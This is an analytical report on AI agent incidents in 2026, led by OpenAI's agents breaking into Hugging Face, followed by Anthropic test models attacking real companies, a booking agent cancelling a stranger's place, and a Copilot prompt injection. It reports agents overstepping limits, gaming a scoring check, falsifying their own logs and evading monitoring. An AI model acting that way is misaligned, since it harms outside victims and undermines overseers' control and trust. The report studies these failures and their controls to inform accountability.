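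OpenAI therefore treated the incident as a software flaw. It repaired the flaw and then gave the same test to the same research model. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. But Artifactory had other flaws. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with finding eight.

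The repair held for a few hours. The first agents in the records that outside investigators examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's log shows an agent on the public internet at 00:06. OpenAI could have kept the hacking test switched off for longer or run it without Artifactory. It did both after the break-in, so both options were available on 7 July, though they would have slowed research.

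### The break-in

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board. Over the next three days, agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. They first ran their own commands on its systems on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

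Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to its own technical account, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to ExploitGym and a similar test. The recovered actions begin on 9 July, when the agents were still working from a hijacked application on another company's cloud. This is probably why Forlini dates the break-in to that day, two days earlier than OpenAI does.

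OpenAI took no action against the agents during these days, and its report gives no sign that anyone there knew what the agents were doing. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other repairs, a change to its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker. Hugging Face also had security flaws to repair, and some users had left their credentials exposed. But Hugging Face had no way of knowing that OpenAI's agents were coming, while OpenAI had received several warnings.

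### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security staff knew that their company's hacking agents had taken over a server less than two weeks earlier. The disclosure described agents that seemed to run on software built for security research, but it named neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym, and the tests continued. Staff would have had to guess that the two events were connected, but a search of OpenAI's records for Hugging Face would probably have confirmed the guess.

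At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity around Artifactory. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

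OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Together the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI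 had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. Of the 533 active there when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the test's scoring program. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both said at first that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags they already had and received full marks.

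The investigators cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, but OpenAI's models had passed all but 22 per cent of the tasks at least once. The models may have passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating, and OpenAI may not have noticed because the check was missing.

The investigation had narrow limits:

- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits.
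- OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later.
- OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers write that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.
- Most of the records were far too long to read in that time, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice.
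- Some of the agents in the attack had falsified small parts of their own records. The researchers found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some editing decisions. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

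The figures of 1,200 and 700 are still reasonably reliable. The researchers had a copy of the main message board, traced a random sample of messages, and concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95 per cent of them.

The decisions of OpenAI's staff are harder to verify. The investigators could not assess the company's response and did not see its technical report before publication, and the May sighting fell outside the period they examined. Almost everything known about 26 May, 27 June and 7 July therefore comes from OpenAI, although California's November lawsuit may reveal more. A company has little reason to invent an alert that its own staff mishandled, so the entry for 27 June is probably accurate, though it may well be incomplete.

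### Two readings of the incident

The Black Hat speakers were Eric Wallace, who researches AI safety at OpenAI, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer there. They concluded that defenders need automation to keep up with agents like these. According to IANS, Dalton said that improvements in AI should help defence more than attack, and advised companies to invest in agents that can "scale out the human factor of incident response". OpenAI sells models that can do this work, so the advice suits its business. But Dalton also said that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

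Parts of the timeline support the speakers. On 19 July, agents did serious damage in the hours it took people to respond to an alert. Hugging Face first noticed its attacker through a system that uses AI to sort security warnings. The company then used AI agents to analyse the attack, and says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

In a second article for WeLiveSecurity, published on 13 August, Anscombe instead called the incident "a human failing to control the AI agents involved" and said the talk had shown that it happened slowly enough for someone to stop it. Anscombe accepted that defenders must also prepare for criminals who put no limits on their agents. Schneier went further and asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

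Anscombe was working from the talk, and the article differs from OpenAI's later report in several places. It puts an attack that used a known flaw in the Linux operating system before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the attack happened on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and played no part in it. The talk may have caused the mistake, because in Willison's timeline the speakers described all the 8–19 July attacks on OpenAI's own systems before they turned to Hugging Face. Anscombe also dates the restart to 8 July instead of 7 July, and writes that the agents wanted to reach Hugging Face from their first task, which in fact involved files on Google Drive.

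Two other differences affect the argument about human failure. Anscombe writes that notes survived the July clean-up and that the restarted agents used them, but OpenAI says the rebuild erased the board. If the notes had survived, the mistake would have been a careless clean-up. But the research model had trained while the old board was in use and was probably repeating what it had learned. In that case the mistake was running the same model again, and a more thorough clean-up would not have prevented the break-in.

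Anscombe also complains that OpenAI had not fully set the task's boundaries and had let agents with different tasks cooperate. But OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, and their instructions were to use only the intended weakness. Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and continued anyway, so the limits existed but OpenAI had not enforced them.

Despite these errors, the technical report supports Anscombe's conclusion better than the talk did. Anscombe's account omits the alert that came between the events of 26 June and the outage. People had plenty of time to act, since that alert came two weeks before the break-in and the sighting in May more than six weeks before. Faster detection would not have helped on 27 June, because the detection worked and people decided to carry on. Automation would have made a difference only if it had stopped the run without asking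 them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives, and put the model's files in restricted storage. It removed Artifactory from the sandboxes and cut most of their outside connections. Agents in high-risk tests now run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also changing how it trains models to discourage cheating and unauthorised access.

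OpenAI's new alert rules deal most directly with what went wrong on 27 June. It is extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

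This reverses the assumption behind the advice of 27 June, which was that the run should continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The rule still depends on what counts as a false alarm. If responders again decide that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, they could let the test continue and believe they had followed the rule. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers a page, but it would not help if somebody answers and makes the wrong decision.

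OpenAI writes, as a sign of progress, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the alert of 27 June had already given staff two weeks' warning.

OpenAI also plans to "clarify decision rights", including who may pause a run and who approves a restart. Since it still needed to clarify this in August, it probably had no clear answer in June. The report assigns duties to teams and committees but does not name anyone who made any of the decisions in the table. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says a review of OpenAI's processes is continuing.

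### How far the case can be generalised

A leading AI developer with its own security staff and monitoring tools lost control of its agents and took weeks to understand what had happened. This supports Anscombe's claim that AI use is outpacing controls, but the evidence comes from only one company over one summer.

Hindsight also makes the staff's decisions look worse. The on-call staff on 27 June may have seen many alerts about hacking tests turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published how many, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff were careless or made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. The May sighting and the July outage are easier to judge because both times staff had direct evidence that agents had broken out of their limits.

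The conditions were unusual as well. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, switched off safeguards and given some of them several days to work on impossible problems. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the software and instructions from its commercial coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside their task to less than one per cent of the original rate. If that result holds, an office agent that answers email is much less likely to behave like this, though few offices have anyone who would notice if it did.

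The case also gives organisations that depend on several suppliers little guidance on how to divide responsibility between companies, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. There has been little dispute about which company should answer for the agents.

Some of the agents' behaviour seems to go beyond this case. Several researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done the same.

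## Other incidents caused by AI agents

Other incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved more parties than the Hugging Face break-in, so it is harder to decide who should answer for them.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models reached the internet during a test and broke into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden flag.

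Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

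Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database of several hundred records. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was not part of the exercise.

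PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until July that the connection was open. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests that day and identified the three incidents on 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but by the time it published, it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither of those two had detected the intrusion.

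In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis that corrected the July account. The July search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the session ended only when the model ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Anthropic also disclosed in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July account does not mention.

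Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued the attack when researchers replayed parts of the run.

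This correction affects who should be held responsible. If the models had good reason to believe what Anthropic told them, most of the blame belongs to whoever left the connection open (Anthropic, Irregular or both). If the models ignored clear evidence to the contrary, Anthropic also has to answer for how it trained them. The second explanation is worse for Anthropic, which makes its account more believable.

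Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It described this as part of a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff look for the causes of a failure rather than someone to punish. Such reviews encourage frankness, but this one does not make clear which company made the original mistake. METR has since agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. OpenAI gave its outside investigators six days on site.

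Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for outside testers. They must verify that a test is sealed off before it begins, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the model as it works. They must also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements of fact. Orders alone may not be enough. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and reminded the model of its limits just before its next step, it stopped 90 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

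On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration. Anthropic had trained the model, but the decision that normally falls to a deployer was made by a public body.

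### The Australian booking case

An Australian named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that was already full. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found and exploited a flaw in the booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. It also found that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the waitlist. Information Age reports that when Andrew asked the assistant to put the stranger back, it replied that it could not.

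ABC News published the story on 10 August. The assistant ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic did not respond to ABC's request for comment. Much of the public account seems to come from Andrew and his messages with the assistant, so it is less certain than Anthropic's account of its own tests.

Commentators disagreed about who was at fault. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the security researcher Florian Roth blamed the request, because Andrew had asked whether the assistant could move him to first place when the system offered no legitimate way to do so. But ABC reported that the first cancellation happened before Andrew asked for anything. If so, Roth's argument does not explain that cancellation. Graham Barlow of TechRadar blamed the booking system.

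The supplier of the booking software probably had the easiest remedy, which was to have the software check that whoever cancelled a place was the person who held it. That check would also have stopped a human intruder. Andrew could have asked to approve each change, but an approval request might not have shown him whose place he was cancelling. Anthropic could have trained the model to leave other people's bookings alone. The person who lost their place had no control over any of these measures.

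The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, published a notice about the case. It told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions, especially when other people may be affected. It told online services to look for flaws and check users' authority. The notice has no advice specifically for companies that build AI models, although the behaviour it describes, using a loophole to achieve a goal in an unwanted way, results partly from training.

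### Agents that delete or leak data

The database deletion that Ben Hanson of Zenity described at Black Hat is a simpler case, because the company that ran the agent also suffered the loss. The company could have required a person to approve deletions, or kept the backups where the agent could not reach them. Hanson chose an example that suited his argument, but companies used both precautions long before they had agents.

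*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs extracted sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. They used a prompt injection in an email, and the user didn't know it was happening. Aim Labs was testing the product, so the case shows a weakness rather than a theft. A customer could have limited which documents Copilot could open, but only Microsoft could change how Copilot handled instructions in an email.

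With OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, much more depends on the user. An expert quoted in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) says the assistant has all three parts of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them would block theft by prompt injection, but would also make the assistant less useful. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said in February that the tool and its security were works in progress. This warning is honest, but it leaves users to judge a risk that many of them cannot assess.

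| Case | Immediate cause | Missing control | Who could have prevented it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Open internet connection and reckless models | Check of the connection, live monitoring | Anthropic and Irregular | The organisations the models broke into |
| Australian booking | Agent used a flaw to cancel a stranger's place | Check of the user's authority, human approval | Booking software supplier, Anthropic, possibly the user | The stranger |
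| Database deletion | Agent used a permitted delete command | Human approval, separate backups | The company using the agent | The same company |
| Copilot leak | Agent followed instructions planted in an email | Separation of instructions from email content, narrower access | Microsoft, and partly its customers | Nobody in the test; customers in a real attack |

The database case was the only one in which the loss fell on the party best placed to prevent it. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked could have used stronger passwords, but they could not have sealed the test environment. When outsiders bear the loss, a developer or deployer has less financial reason to pay for controls, unless a court, contract or regulator makes it pay for the damage.

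### METR's collection and its call for investigations

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. METR grades each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. It found both in 25 cases. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

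That conclusion supports Anscombe's complaint about missing controls, because it implies that adequate controls existed but companies had not always applied them. The conclusion may already be out of date. The total was 44 when METR published the collection in May, before the summer's break-ins. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own records, and in October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

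The collection also leaves out many failures that matter to deployers. METR was studying misbehaviour by models, so it included only cases in which an agent deliberately defied its user. That excludes an agent that an attacker tricks into leaking a file, or one that deletes a database by mistake. The list is therefore a poor guide to how often companies lose data through agents.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access they would need:

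- the models involved, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete records of what the agents did
- interviews with staff
- tools to search the training data for similar behaviour

A full investigation could take weeks or months and would try to establish which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR has an interest in the proposal because it carries out such investigations and raises money for them. The proposal is still much better than letting companies investigate themselves. But most of METR's questions are about why the model misbehaved. To decide who is accountable for the Hugging Face break-in, investigators would also need to ask who let the test continue on 27 June and who approved the restart.

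Companies can also refuse to let outsiders investigate an incident. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, and say that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise.

### Why incident collections cannot show how common failures are

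Most collections of incidents depend on what companies choose to publish. METR took 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more of them because it publishes more, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. California now alleges 80 losses of control at OpenAI. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

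Four days after Anthropic's disclosure, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advised companies that testing agents with weakened safeguards might expose them to criminal and civil claims. Companies may respond by improving their tests or by being more careful about what they admit.

Some incidents never reach a collection because the victim does not know about them. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and probably would not have found out if Anthropic had not searched its own records. A small business would be even less likely to find out if its attacker kept no such records or did not want to share them.

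Growth in an incident collection is also hard to interpret. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, added 109 entries between February and April 2026, but some of the events happened earlier. Press attention affects the numbers too. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists a cancelled place in a fitness class in its incident monitor, but a more damaging failure that a company kept quiet would not appear there. AI wrote the summary in the OECD's entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026).

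Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody counts the times agents work without trouble. Anthropic's July review, a partial exception, covered 141,006 test runs and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and the rate among runs with an open connection may have been much higher. The models had also been told to hack something, so the figure does not apply to an agent that books classes or answers email.

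## Surveys and counts of AI use, controls and software flaws

Unlike incident collections, surveys can include organisations where nothing went wrong, so they are a better test of Anscombe's claim that AI use is growing faster than the controls on it. The best test would be to ask the same organisations about both every year, but the available figures fall well short of that.

### How many businesses and employees use AI

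The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of them used AI, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports that the share was just over 21 per cent in the second quarter. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put it at one in four.

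Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the bureau changed its question that month. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only for its accounts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI, measured by the old question, grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

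In late 2025, just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, which was close to TechInformed's second-quarter figure. Businesses as a group therefore had about half a year's notice of this growth to prepare controls.

Use by individual employees is more common. In August 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily, according to the polling company Gallup. A year earlier, the figures were 45, 23 and 10 per cent (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use grew proportionally much faster than occasional use.

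Some of these employees probably work for businesses that do not think they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. But Allen reports that about 41 per cent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November. Even if everyone at the 18 per cent of firms used it, about 9 per cent of workers would be using AI elsewhere. Some may be teachers or civil servants, whom a business survey does not cover. The rest work for employers who do not know about the AI and so cannot control it.

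None of these figures separates agents from other AI. The office manager at the architecture practice would count as a user in the same way whether she asked a chatbot to shorten a letter or gave an agent access to the payroll. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches does cover agents, but only as tools for security teams. Half of the organisations in the study used agents to hunt for threats and contain attacks, and 18 per cent used them to find and manage software flaws. These figures do not show how many companies let agents send email or make payments.

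### IBM's survey of breached organisations

The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* gives the 2026 sample as 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions, with 3,558 interviews. All the organisations had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier ungoverned AI creates new risks*.

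Most of the results on controls come from IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026); the policy figure is from Emerging Europe:

- 40 per cent of the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data.
- Fewer than half were "actively securing non-human identities", meaning the accounts that programs such as agents use.
- 68 per cent had no AI governance policy in place. About half of these were still writing one.
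- Roughly one in five reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Of those, 92 per cent "lacked proper AI access controls".

The first two results relate to least privilege. IBM's article gives no figures for the other controls that speakers at Black Hat recommended, such as listing the company's agents, naming an owner for each, logging what they did and having a way to shut them down. It describes non-human identities as "difficult to inventory, monitor and govern", but does not count the organisations that manage to do so.

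The policy figure is weaker evidence about controls. The office manager could have clicked "allow" even at a firm with a written policy, and some companies may have no policy because they hardly use AI.

The 92 per cent figure is the most striking result and the easiest to misread, because it describes only about 120 organisations, all of which had just had their AI attacked. Their controls were probably weaker than those of organisations in general. The word "proper" adds to the bias, since few managers would call a control proper after an attacker had got past it.

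The same result could still suggest that access controls help. If the 40 per cent and the 92 per cent measured the same thing, about 4 per cent of the organisations with access controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 30 per cent of those without. The real difference is probably smaller, because the questions were worded differently and the victims answered with hindsight. Companies with access controls may also be more careful in general.

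Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and security automation products that its findings favour. The sample probably exaggerates the gap, because organisations that have suffered a breach are likely to have worse security than average. But the study is also biased in the other direction, because it misses organisations whose monitoring is too poor to detect a breach.

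IBM also found that AI-related breaches often had familiar causes, such as vulnerable applications, badly configured cloud services and compromised connections between programs. This fits Forrester's complaint that the conference had neglected ordinary systems. A company could prevent many of these breaches without buying AI-specific security products.

### More flaws found, and somewhat more exploited

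Weston's keynote at Black Hat was about software flaws becoming less rare, and public counts support him. Security researchers register flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each one a number. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, counted 100,222 for 2026 on 13 November. It also cites another tracker, CVE.ICU, which counted 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU had counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025.

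The trackers' totals differ. VulnCheck had put the year's total at 93,450 in an analysis dated 9 November, and nearly 7,000 flaws are unlikely to have appeared in four days. But every count is about double the 2025 total, with weeks of the year left, and far above the mid-year forecast of 66,000 in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people searching for flaws with AI. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, mentions other causes: the organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, and many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Most of these flaws existed before anyone found them, so a higher count does not mean software has become worse. The share of flaws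 classed as critical has roughly halved as the total has grown, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026).

The number of flaws attackers exploit matters more. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4 per cent and describes it as stable. If the share was 1.4 per cent in both years, attackers exploited about 670 flaws in 2025 and about 1,400 so far in 2026.

But the share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited flaws that year, about 1.8 per cent of the total. On that basis, 1,400 would be an increase of about 60 per cent. Even that increase may be too high, because 1,400 is calculated from a rounded percentage. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports an actual count of 495 for the first half of 2026. Attackers would have had to start exploiting another 900 in four and a half months to reach 1,400.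 At the first-half pace, the total for the year would be about 990, only 12 per cent more than in 2025.

Google's researchers found a larger increase in a smaller set of flaws. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Record. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds. Judging from both sources, attackers seem to be exploiting more flaws than last year, but probably not twice as many.

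VulnCheck calculates the 1.4 per cent by dividing the number of flaws first exploited in a period, however old they are, by the number published in that period, so it is also not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. The ratio was 2.7 per cent in late 2023 and 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It has fallen mainly because the number of published flaws has grown fast. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years after publication, and Garrity warns that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up.

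Attacks may be getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200. Flaws found with AI were no more dangerous than others, since attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify as found that way, or 1.3 per cent.

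In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises security teams to prioritize by evidence of exploitation, exposure and likely damage to the business, which is close to what Andersen of CISA asked for at the conference.

Attackers also target AI products. Of the 495 flaws in Garrity's count, 28 were in AI systems, including tools for building and running agents. Attackers who broke into one such tool, LangFlow, collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In November, the security company Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that companies had fixed the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately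 were still open. Even a deployer that carefully limits an agent's permissions can be exposed through the software that connects the agent to other systems.

### Who repairs a reported flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in open-source software normally reports it privately to the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers have to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, and write and release a patch. Companies that build products on the code must then adopt the new version, and their customers must install it. The finder usually agrees to keep the details secret for a fixed time, traditionally 90 days, so that users can protect themselves before attackers learn of the flaw.

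Anthropic publishes unusually full figures on this process. It uses its Claude models to search open-source software, as part of the work it began under Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
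| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A lower figure for repairs has had more attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity went through Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. Anthropic's own total of 629 gives about 12 per cent. The totals differ because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied, whereas Garrity used only the ledger's status column, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

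Garrity also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair to maintainers, who cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about. It also leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products without listing them in the ledger. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck advertises its own products at the end of the analysis. But on either count, maintainers have not yet patched most of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

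The delay starts before a report reaches maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic has many confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. The new service lets maintainers ask for scans and receive the results directly, which removes the queue at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to sort real flaws from false alarms.

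Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. By contrast, Anthropic gives a figure of 94.2 per cent for confirmed findings, but this covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. An inflated rating wastes a maintainer's time by moving a minor problem to the front of the queue.

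Some maintainers have started to protect themselves. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. In May, Anthropic wrote that some projects had asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

A smaller scanning project had better results. KIberblick, a site that runs its own AI search for flaws, says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 it reported to 15 projects. It attributes this to checking each flaw and attaching evidence before reporting it. The figures are the site's own, and 120 reports are easier to handle than thousands. Still, the difference suggests that maintainers can keep up when those who find flaws do more of this checking themselves.

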